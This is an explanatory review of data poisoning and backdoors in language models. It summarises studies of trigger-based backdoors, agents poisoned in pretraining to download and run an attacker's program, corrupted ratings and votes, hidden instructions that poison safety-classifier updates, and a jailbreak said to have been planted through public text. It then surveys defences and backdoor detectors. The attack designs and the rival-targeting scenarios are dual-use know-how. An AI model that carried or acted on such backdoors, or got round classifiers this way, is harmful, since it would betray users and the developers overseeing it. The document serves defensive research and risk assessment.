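Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. An attacker who needed 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would have to supply about 6 billion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the percentage matters.

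The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. The rest, all at the two smaller sizes, got half or double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They wanted the model to write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

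The team judged the result by *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled text. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The larger model learned the backdoor just as well and at about the same stage of training. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models see more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but also learn more from each example. That can't be the whole explanation, because models of the same size learned the backdoor about equally well when trained on half or double the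 usual amount of text. The clean text probably does little to dilute the poison because it almost never contains the trigger, so it rarely teaches the model to respond to the trigger differently.

The team found the same pattern with another behaviour. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, using poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more examples when many arrived in the same training step, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, but the speed varied between the three versions they tried, and they drew no conclusion about which kinds of backdoor last.

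Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, or whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents. They also trained their models on much less text, relative to model size, than many commercial models. None was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, while Olmo 3's data mix held about 185 tokens per parameter of its larger model.

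Document length matters too. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the web comments that Graf and colleagues planted had about 50. So 250 comments would contain only 3% as much poisoned text, and nobody has shown that this is enough to create a backdoor. Getting 250 comments into a training set would take 6,300 posted comments, which is therefore a low estimate of the number a backdoor would require.

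### How general quality falls

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied the damage to ordinary text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with various shares of poisoned tokens. For each one they also trained a clean twin, with the same design and the same amount of training, and compared the two on clean text that neither had seen. If ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, the results roughly fit a power law:

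Δ = (poisoned perplexity / clean perplexity) − 1 ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 5%. The constant *C* sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent *a* sets how fast the damage grows with the share. When the share rises tenfold, the damage rises by a factor of 10^*a*, which is 10 if *a* = 1 and 100 if *a* = 2. In this invented example, a share of 0.1% raises perplexity by 0.05%:

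| Exponent | Damage at 0.01% | Damage at 0.1% | Damage at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| *a* = 1.5 | 0.0016% | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| *a* = 2 | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 5% |

The exponent also determines how much damage a filter prevents. Removing 90% of the poison removes 99% of the damage if *a* = 2, but only 90% of the damage if *a* = 1.

The simplest theory predicts *a* = 2. Training looks for the weights that give the lowest *loss*, or average prediction error, and near its lowest point the loss curves like the bottom of a bowl. Take a model with one weight, *w*, measured from its best value on clean data. Moving it raises the clean loss by ½*Hw*², where *H* is the steepness of the bowl. The poisoned text pulls the weight to one side with slope *g*. Training on the mixture minimises

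(1 − ε) × ½*Hw*² + ε*gw*

For a small share, the minimum is at *w* ≈ −ε*g*/*H*. Putting this back into the clean loss gives a rise of

½*H* × (ε*g*/*H*)² = ε²*g*²/(2*H*)

The weight moves in proportion to ε, but the loss rises with ε² because it is almost flat near its minimum. For small changes, the relative rise in perplexity is about the same as the rise in loss. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for a model with many weights, as long as the loss is smooth and the clean model has reached a true minimum.

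The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed during training. When every model had trained for the length recommended for its size, both *C* and *a* were higher in larger models. The exponent started near 1 in both small and larger models, then fell in the small ones and rose in the larger ones as training went on. An exponent close to 0 would mean that a little poison does nearly as much harm as a lot. The damage from a given share of poison therefore depends on the model and on how long it trains.

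Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because training stops before the model reaches the bottom of the bowl. On a slope, even a small push changes the loss in proportion to its size, which gives *a* = 1. Longer training leaves the clean model with less still to learn, but it also gives the poison more time to build up in patterns that the model learns slowly. If *T* is the training time, β is the rate at which the unfinished learning shrinks and γ is the rate at which the poison's influence grows, the two main terms are roughly

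Δ ≈ ε*T*^(γ−β) + ½ε²*T*^(2γ)

They are about equal when *T* is close to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). At that point, both are proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)). With invented values of β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, this exponent is about 1.33. The argument holds only if real training runs stop near this point, which nobody has established, so the measured law is better supported than the explanation for it.

The law also may not hold for very small shares of poisoned data. Halder and colleagues solved a simplified model exactly and found that the exponent depends on how many clean examples the model has. If it has plenty of clean examples of everything, they dilute the poison everywhere. If it has only a few clean examples of some things, a single poisoned example can outweigh them. In one version of the calculation, the exponent is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the poison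 to a hundredth cuts the damage only to a tenth, so trace amounts could do more harm than a curve fitted at higher shares predicts.

The type of poison also limits how far the result applies. Halder and colleagues used imitation chats in which a fixed trigger came before either random characters or French text. A model can learn to produce such output only after the trigger, which protects its ordinary performance. Faulty code with no trigger lacks that signal, and could well do more damage at the same share of the training data.

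A developer can estimate the exponent for the poison it worries about by training small models at two or more shares:

*a* = log(Δ₂/Δ₁) / log(ε₂/ε₁)

If poisoning 1% of the training data raises perplexity by 0.4% and poisoning 10% raises it by 8%, then *a* = log 20 / log 10, or about 1.3. The developer should repeat the test with several model sizes and training lengths, because one value of *a* won't hold for all of them.

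### What a rival could gain

A rival that wants a developer's customers gains little from a backdoor that produces nonsense after a phrase nobody types. But the rival could put the trigger on web pages or in files that customers' AI agents are likely to read. It could also pretend to discover the backdoor and publicize it, in which case a handful of working examples would be enough to damage the developer's reputation.

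Broad damage would hurt ordinary users directly, but it would take an enormous amount of text. To make up 0.1% of a training set as large as Olmo 3's, an attacker would need about 119 million comments of 50 tokens to reach the data. Since only about 4% of posted comments get through, the attacker would have to post roughly 3 billion. The resulting loss in performance might still be too small for customers to notice.

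Benchmarks would show a large loss of performance before release, but they might not show a small one. Halder and colleagues could measure tiny differences because they trained every model twice, once with poison and once without. A developer that spends millions of dollars on a single run has no unpoisoned model for comparison, so it has to judge without one whether its model is slightly worse than it should have been.

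A rival's best target may be one narrow subject. Suppose a training set has 10,000 pages about a programming library, and someone adds 1,000 pages of plausible but faulty examples. The added pages would be a negligible share of the training set but 9% of its pages about that library. Programmers who ask about the library would get bad answers without typing any trigger, and general benchmarks would probably miss the problem. No experiment described here tests this directly, but it fits the finding that poison does most harm where clean examples are scarce.

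### Agents that run an attacker's commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more harmful behaviour in pretraining data and tracked it through to a finished product. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean post-training data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could later replace that program without changing the model again.

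They tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a computer at that company. With poison making up 0.1% of the tokens, the finished agents responded to the triggers at these rates:

| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Unusual characters |
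|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command. This is a reasonable measure for an agent that meets a trigger many times, but the chance on a single attempt is lower. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of 92.7% implies an average of at least 8% per attempt, and 10.5% implies at least 0.35%.

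How the poison was written made a great difference. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how software normally behaves. In the largest model, imitation chat transcripts, the usual method, worked on only 3.2% of tasks with the file path and on none with the unusual characters. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than it corrects a false belief. Prose is also harder for developers to filter out.

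Post-training barely weakened the strongest backdoor. In the largest model, the file path triggered it on 92.0% of tasks after the model had imitated example answers, 91.3% after it had learned from preferences, and 92.7% after it had practised by trial and error. In contrast, Graf and colleagues found that larger models mostly lost a planted preference between companies during tuning. This may be because their example answers were more relevant to how a model compares companies than clean command-line tasks are to one false rule about file paths. Both sets of experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so neither reliably predicts what a commercial model would keep.

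These results only partly support the idea that a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents, two thousand times the number that taught models to write nonsense. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the unusual characters still worked on 1.4% of tasks in the largest model, compared with 20.0% for a matching run at the full rate. With 50,000 documents, they worked on only 0.8%. The team had one run at each of the lower levels and attributes the smaller effect of the larger dose to chance. A complicated action that has to survive post-training evidently takes much more poison than a burst of random text. The experiment can't show whether that larger number stays fixed as training sets grow, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

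The results support the other half of the contrast more clearly. Even 500,000 poisoned documents had no visible effect on ordinary performance, so a developer could run every usual test without noticing a problem. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on the ordinary test tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the attack tasks with the trigger removed.

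A file path trigger makes a backdoor more useful to a rival, though, because a trigger that is rare overall can be common at one company. If an attacker chose the name of a large customer's software, the agent could fail at that customer every day and work normally for everyone else.

### Poisoned examples, ratings and votes

Souly and colleagues also tested post-training, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service. They note that an attacker might gain access through outside contractors, but that researchers have not closely studied how practical this would be.

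*Preference data* consists of judgements about which of two answers is better. A developer can train a model on these judgements directly or use them to train a *reward model*, which scores the main model's answers during training. According to Souly and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that corrupted judgements can introduce a backdoor during the reward model's training, which then passes to the main model. A paid rater could therefore insert a backdoor without writing any of the model's training text.

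Ordinary users may also be able to poison a model's training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access could change a model for everybody by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so the user can enter a prompt that sometimes produces a false statement, then approve the false answers and reject the true ones. When the researchers trained the model on these votes, it learned invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits.

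One person's votes can matter even among millions of users if the subject is obscure, because few others vote on it. If nobody else has asked about a small company's finances, the attacker supplies all the feedback on that topic. The attack also works only if a developer trains on users' votes without checking them much. Limiting how far any one account can influence a topic would make the attack harder, though someone with many accounts could get around the limit.

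Material from other developers' models may also carry preferences that are hard to filter out. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes experiments with example answers designed to make a model fond of a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. Even after the researchers removed every answer that mentioned the subject, models trained on the rest acquired the preference, including models from different families. Ai2 removed answers that mentioned other developers from Olmo 3's post-training data, and these experiments suggest that such filters can leave much of the other models' influence in place. However, the experiments changed models' attitudes, and they don't show that a model's mistakes in mathematics would spread in the same way.

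### A safety filter that blocks the wrong requests

Many developers protect their main model with a *safety classifier*, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier needs frequent updates because people keep finding new jailbreaks. In a method called Rapid Response, another model writes variations of each new jailbreak, and the developer trains the classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and other developers use this method, and describes a way to use it against them.

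The attackers hid extra instructions inside working jailbreaks. When a second model tried to write variations of these jailbreaks, it followed the hidden instructions and wrote harmless requests instead. These requests went into a classifier's training data labelled as dangerous, and the classifier learned to block anything similar. The training set had 6,000 examples, and each poisoned jailbreak produced about three, so the attackers needed only 18 poisoned jailbreaks to poison 1% of the set.

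At that rate, the classifier blocked 98% of legitimate questions about professional law, 96% about econometrics and 47% about high-school biology. It could also learn to block requests by format or by a name they contained. One version rejected every multiple-choice question, and another rejected 95% of requests that mentioned ChatGPT but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. Classifiers trained on clean data rejected almost none of the exam questions, in any format.

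The evidence is weaker for attacks on ordinary requests in general. Huang and colleagues say in their introduction that up to 88% of requests were blocked at a 1% poisoning rate, but their main results for four collections of everyday requests show 39% to 50% blocked at a 5% rate. The evidence for narrow attacks is much stronger, and a rival might prefer them because they are harder to notice.

If legal questions were 2% of a developer's traffic, blocking 98% of them would raise the overall rejection rate by about two percentage points. In the tests by subject, the classifier also rejected an average of 4.7% of questions outside the target subject. The same rate across the rest of the traffic would add nearly five more points, and a rise that large should be easy to spot. But an attack on a format can be more precise. When Huang and colleagues targeted exam questions written in HTML, the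 classifier blocked all of them and no more than 0.3% of the same questions in other formats.

This attack suits a rival better than poisoning pretraining data. It needs few documents, affects ordinary users who haven't typed a secret phrase, and takes effect when the classifier is next updated. The main model would still pass its benchmarks if the developer ran them without the classifier. Users would just see the product start refusing reasonable questions. Recovery should be quicker, since restoring an older classifier is far easier than repeating a pretraining run.

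Huang and colleagues attacked a copy of Rapid Response built with Meta's Llama Guard 4, not a developer's live system. The attack's success also depended on which model wrote the variations. When they replaced that model with one trained to ignore hidden instructions, the share of legal questions blocked fell from 98% to 0%. They used fixed, handwritten instructions, and expect an attacker who adapted them to the defence to do better. Still, the result shows that a developer can remove much of the danger by choosing that model carefully.

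The same team used a related method to make the classifier miss dangerous requests. After 1% poisoning, it let through as many as 96% of a set of harmful requests when they included a certain phrase. This is more subversion than sabotage, but an attacker who only wants to annoy customers with false alarms can also weaken safety if the developer responds by relaxing the classifier, which would then let more dangerous requests through.

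### Was DeepSeek R1 poisoned?

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), which they cite, offers only thin evidence for this.

Pliny the Liberator had published a GitHub collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. In early 2025, a prompt that told DeepSeek's R1 to recall Pliny's work and free itself in the same way got past the model's safeguards, apparently without any internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the collection and that this had caused the failure. They also cited a July 2024 prediction that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

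R1 was quite likely trained on something by or about Pliny, since developers commonly train on public code and web pages. It is much less clear that this caused the failure. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator don't report finding the collection in DeepSeek's training data, testing the prompt on a model trained without the collection, or replacing Pliny's name with an invented one. R1 might have followed any confident instruction to drop its rules. DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak at the time, as Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* found using three other techniques that required little or no expertise.

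A similar case from the same weeks had a different cause. Pliny broke the safeguards of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. According to Pliny, the model had used its search tool to find instructions that Pliny had put on the web months earlier. Some observers called this data poisoning, but in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich classed it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions in a page it has just read. He added that the same text could become data poisoning if a later model trained on it. The case is good evidence that Pliny planted text on purpose, but it is no evidence that planted text had changed any model's weights.

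The writers also had a stake in the answer. Pliny was describing a personal success, and Figueroa worked for 0DIN, which published the post and sells tools for finding such weaknesses.

A convincing test would start by cutting the model off from the internet and running the prompt many times, with Pliny's name and with several invented ones. If only Pliny's name worked, the training data would be the likely cause. Researchers could then search the data for the collection and train two small models, one with the collection and one without it. Olmo 3's training data is public, so anyone could search it, but DeepSeek has not released the data for R1.

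Until someone does this work, we can say only that R1 may have learned a jailbreak from public text. That would be a case of weakened safeguards rather than general quality loss, since nobody has claimed that Pliny's text made R1 worse at its ordinary work.

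## Screening training data and testing models for poisoning

A developer can look for poison in its training data and again in the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne treat these as separate layers of defence. The data checks come first because the developer can drop a single bad document before training, but may have to discard the whole training run if it finds a backdoor afterwards.

### Fixed snapshots

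A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the data that nobody edits afterwards. The developer computes a *hash* of each file in the snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does. Hashing the list of hashes gives a single fingerprint for the whole dataset. Before each training run, software recomputes the hashes and stops if any have changed.

This protects against an insider, an intruder or a supplier who alters a file after collection, but not against a page that was already poisoned when the crawler copied it. If the developer also records where each document came from, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, it can later find every page it took from a website that turns out to be hostile.

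Checking files against recorded hashes discards no good data when a developer stores its own copies, but it can discard a lot when a dataset is only a list of web addresses, because many harmless images no longer match their original hashes. A failed check is easy to notice because loading stops. The danger is that someone could change a file and its recorded hash together, which would pass the check, so the hashes should be stored in a system that the people who handle the data cannot edit.

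### Source limits and deduplication

A source limit caps how much text one website, account or supplier can contribute, either overall or on one subject. Suppose the 1,000 faulty pages in the earlier programming-library example, 9% of the total, all come from one website. A limit of 100 pages per site cuts their share to about 1%. But if 2,000 of the sound pages came from the library's official documentation, the limit also removes 1,900 of those, which are probably the best pages on the subject. The developer can exempt sites it has checked by hand. The attacker can evade the limit by spreading the 1,000 pages over ten sites.

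Limits therefore work best against bulk publishers, such as the Pravda network, and do little against comments scattered over thousands of sites. The limits should apply to the final mix, after any text has been repeated. Ai2 repeated its highest-scoring text up to seven times for Olmo 3, so 250 poisoned documents with high scores could have become 1,750.

Deduplication also helps defend against bulk poisoning. Removing copies of whole pages loses little good data, but it did not stop the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. Removing repeated passages might have stopped them, but it would also remove software licences, standard code and famous quotations, and an attacker can avoid it by varying the wording. Page counts may show when limits or deduplication have failed, so a developer should compare each site's and each subject's share with the previous snapshot and investigate sudden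 jumps.

### Content filters and human readers

Ordinary quality filters are poor at telling hostile text from harmless text. In a test by Graf and colleagues, they cut the share of planted text by only about a quarter. Graf and colleagues assume attackers can run published filters on their own text before posting it. A developer that publishes its filters, as Ai2 does, could keep at least one private.

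Filters designed to detect poison do better against crude attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a dataset with a hidden, made-up trigger word. One searched for unusually frequent words, and the other used a language model to judge each example. Both removed every poisoned example, but the language model also removed 6% of the clean ones, while the word filter removed none.

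Human readers can't make up for what filters miss. Suppose that 250 documents in a collection of a billion are bad, so a random document has a probability *p* = 250/1,000,000,000 of being bad. The chance that *n* random documents are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad document, this has to fall to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p* = 12 million

Reading 12 million documents at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people. This estimate assumes that reviewers recognize every bad document they read. If they recognize only half, they have to read about 24 million. The amount of reading grows in proportion to the size of the collection, so with 250 bad documents among the 9.7 billion that Olmo 3 had after deduplication, reviewers would need to read about 116 million. Finding one bad document would leave the other 249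 in place, but it would give the developer something to search for.

Reading a random sample of documents works much better against bulk poisoning. If 0.1% of documents are bad, a reviewer who reads about 3,000 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer can read that many for every snapshot.

Software can scan every document, but it raises false alarms. In a corpus of a billion documents, a filter that caught all 250 bad ones and wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag a million clean ones. That is too many to review, but the developer could discard them all and lose only 0.1% of its data. The loss is more serious if the mistakes are concentrated in one dialect or subject, so the developer should check what kinds of text it is discarding. The filter leaves no record of the poison it misses, so the developer has to estimate how much got through with a HALFLIFE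 audit.

### Checks on suppliers

Post-training data comes from fewer suppliers than web text, so a developer can require more information from each one. This can include the name and version of any model that wrote the examples, the instructions given to that model, and a list of people who could edit the results. If the model is open, the developer can run it to generate the examples instead of accepting finished text.

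A developer can check human raters by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. If a rater corrupts 2% of judgements at random, 150 of these hidden questions give a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupted judgement. A rater who corrupts answers on only one subject will escape unless the hidden questions cover that subject.

These checks discard little good data unless the developer rejects a supplier's whole delivery. To notice when the checks fail, the developer can pay two suppliers to do some of the same work and look for disagreement. Agreement is reassuring only if the suppliers worked independently, because two companies that used the same tampered model could make the same mistakes.

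### Clean reference runs

In a reference run, the developer trains a small model on text that it has good reason to trust and compares it with a model of the same size trained on the full mix. Halder and colleagues used comparisons with a clean model to measure very small losses. Outside an experiment, though, the two datasets will differ in many ways besides poison. It is more informative to train one small model on the full mix and several others on the same mix with a different source removed each time.

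With ten sources, that means 11 models. If each had a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, all 11 together would take only about 0.1% of the computing needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model on Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens. (Computing grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens.)

These runs can reveal a source that lowers general quality, but they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. The runs don't use up good data, since the trusted text can also go into the final run, but dropping a suspect source discards all its good pages.

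A reference run can also miss real damage. Runs on small models may understate the problem, because the same share of poison can do more harm to larger ones. Noise in test scores can also hide damage. If GPQA scores varied as much as Olmo 3's, a developer would have to run the test about 18 times on each model before a one-point gap was twice its standard error. Even then, the gap might come from chance differences in training, which only repeated training runs can rule out.

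### Certified defence by voting

None of these checks guarantees anything. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the result. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provided one for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers:

1. Divide the training data into, say, 1,000 parts. A fixed rule assigns each example to one part by its own content, so adding an example doesn't move any others.
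2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Have all the models vote, and use the most popular answer.

Each poisoned example reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that 620 models label a request "safe" and 380 label it "dangerous". Every changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser, which narrows the gap of 240 by two:

(620 − 380) / 2 = 120

So 119 poisoned examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain, and 120 can at most produce a tie. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this kind of guarantee covers backdoors as well as poisoning that needs no trigger.

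The strength of the guarantee depends on how well the models learn from small parts of the data. Levine and Feizi's method guaranteed the answer against more than 500 added images for at least half of the test images of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number was nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) refined the method but raised the share of images with a guarantee by less than five percentage points.

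The method is impractical for large language models because the developer would have 1,000 weak models instead of one strong one, and would have to run them all for every answer. Each model would see only a thousandth of the training data. For Olmo 3, that is about 6 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 300 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size of the larger Olmo 3 model. Training all 1,000 would not necessarily cost more than training one, because each sees so little data.

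Voting also requires a short list of possible answers, because 1,000 models asked for an essay would write 1,000 different ones. The models could vote on one token at a time, but the votes would split wherever several words fit equally well, and the guarantee would shrink. Voting would not help against bulk poisoning either. If 0.1% of 9.7 billion documents were poisoned, each of the 1,000 parts would contain about 9,700 of them.

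The method is better suited to a safety classifier, which only has to allow or block a request, but its requirements are demanding even there. To withstand the 60 poisoned examples in Huang and colleagues' 6,000-example training set, a developer could train 200 classifiers on 30 examples each, but at least 161 of them would have to agree.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop software that could tell poisoned models from clean ones. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), scores the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0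 is perfect.

The two main approaches were *weight analysis*, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model, and *trigger inversion*, which tests the model's behaviour by searching for an input that sets off a hidden response. The table compares one simple weight-analysis method with the best reported trigger-inversion score in the same rounds.

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
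|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, randomized, 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis is fast, but its accuracy falls on large, complex models. It also works best with a collection of similar models known to be clean or poisoned. The TrojAI teams had hundreds of such models, but a developer with one new frontier model has no comparable collection.

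In the 2024 round on language models, the top four detectors scored 1.00. One of them, BAIT, looks for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It tries each token as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same fixed text, whatever the question. This works even when a backdoor needs two triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this design could keep a backdoor dormant during a developer's tests. Across 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

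These results overstate how well the detectors work. To enter the 2024 round, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as chance. Detectors from an earlier round on question answering did much better, with scores typically falling by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to be conclusive, but the weakness matters because an unreliable backdoor may be enough against an agent that encounters the trigger every day.

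Detectors tuned for one round often did badly on another. Some also flagged clean models that had "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these too, so these false alarms may still point to faults worth fixing. The programme did not test frontier models with more than 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem.

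### Newer scanners for language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on three signs:

- When the trigger appears, the model's internal attention fixes on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the answer becomes unusually predictable.
- Given only the formatting markers that normally surround a chat, a backdoored model tends to reproduce parts of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
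- Part of a trigger, or a slightly wrong version, often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

The scanner collects the text that the model reproduces, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed hidden responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, where the output varies.

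Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It needs the model's weights, so a developer can use it but a customer who reaches the model over the internet cannot. The scanner also produces a candidate trigger, which the developer can test before discarding an expensive model.

Other methods give only a hint of the trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds prompts related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. For a backdoor triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts about playing an archaic character. None of them set off the backdoor, so an investigator would still have to guess the lines.

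Developers can also watch for backdoors while a model is in use. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on language models' internal activity to detect when a backdoor was active. The probes reached a median AUC of 0.993, but averaged only 0.865 when the poisoned training examples had placed the hidden response at a random distance after the trigger. Such probes can raise an alarm in time to block an answer, even if nobody has found the trigger.

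Testing the finished model doesn't require discarding any training data, but a false alarm can lead a developer to delay or cancel a release, and a missed backdoor may go undetected until somebody uses it. These scanners also look for triggers or fixed responses, so they wouldn't detect that a model had become worse at using one programming library. To detect that, a developer needs detailed tests on the subjects that matter most to its customers.

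### Poison that filters do not recognize

The filters that caught the made-up trigger word failed against Draganov and colleagues' own attack, which makes a model favor a subject by training it on answers that never mention it. They had another model write brief answers, then deleted any that matched one of about 100 telltale patterns or in which a separate model detected any approval of the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless.

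Draganov and colleagues next gave a filtering model a full description of the attack, including its target, its method and some examples. The table shows how many poisoned examples this informed filter flagged, and how often GPT-4.1 named the subject as its favourite after training on the data. For comparison, it also includes data with 10% of examples removed at random and data paraphrased by another model.

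| Subject | Examples flagged | Named after random removal | Named after informed filter | Named after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, and none worked reliably. The filters flagged poisoned examples about as rarely as clean ones. Paraphrasing helped more but only partly stopped the attack. A classifier trained on actual poisoned examples stopped it for Stalin but not for the other three subjects.

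Testing the trained models was somewhat more successful. When Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things, a judging model found something odd in every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questioning became much less effective when the researchers made the poisoned models' preference appear only after a trigger.

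This is strong evidence against relying on filters alone, but the attack needs unusual access. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the version with a trigger was half poisoned. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a fixed number of documents, but the effect of this attack depended on the share of poisoned examples. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. Someone posting comments on the web could hardly poison such a large share of a dataset, but a supplier whose model writes most of a post-training dataset could. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would spot the pattern.

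Limiting how much post-training data comes from any one model might weaken this attack, even though filters cannot recognize it. A developer could test this by training small models on different shares of one supplier's data and checking whether their preferences change.

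## Protecting training code, hardware and staff access

An attacker can spoil a training run even when the data is clean, by interfering with the code, the chips or the accounts of the people who run it. *Becoming the trainer* describes how Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM attack clients' training systems to test their security. Such a system usually has a code repository, notebooks in which researchers launch experiments, rented computers that do the training, storage for the results, and a registry of the best models.

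All of Hawkins's attacks relied on a valid login. Attackers commonly find logins in shared folders, on staff computers, or in code published by mistake. One login often leads to others, because notebooks and training machines hold passwords for other systems. Many training systems automatically fetch and run the latest code, so an attacker who can change the code may not need a login for the training machines.

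The damage can be obvious, or small enough to pass for ordinary trouble:

| Point of attack | Obvious damage | Damage that looks like ordinary trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Code or settings | The run crashes | The model learns slightly less from each step |
| Software packages | Training won't start | Calculations take a few percent longer |
| *Checkpoints* (saved copies of a half-trained model) | The file won't load after a crash | Training resumes from a slightly damaged model |
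| Arithmetic | The model produces nonsense | Occasional wrong numbers shift the weights |
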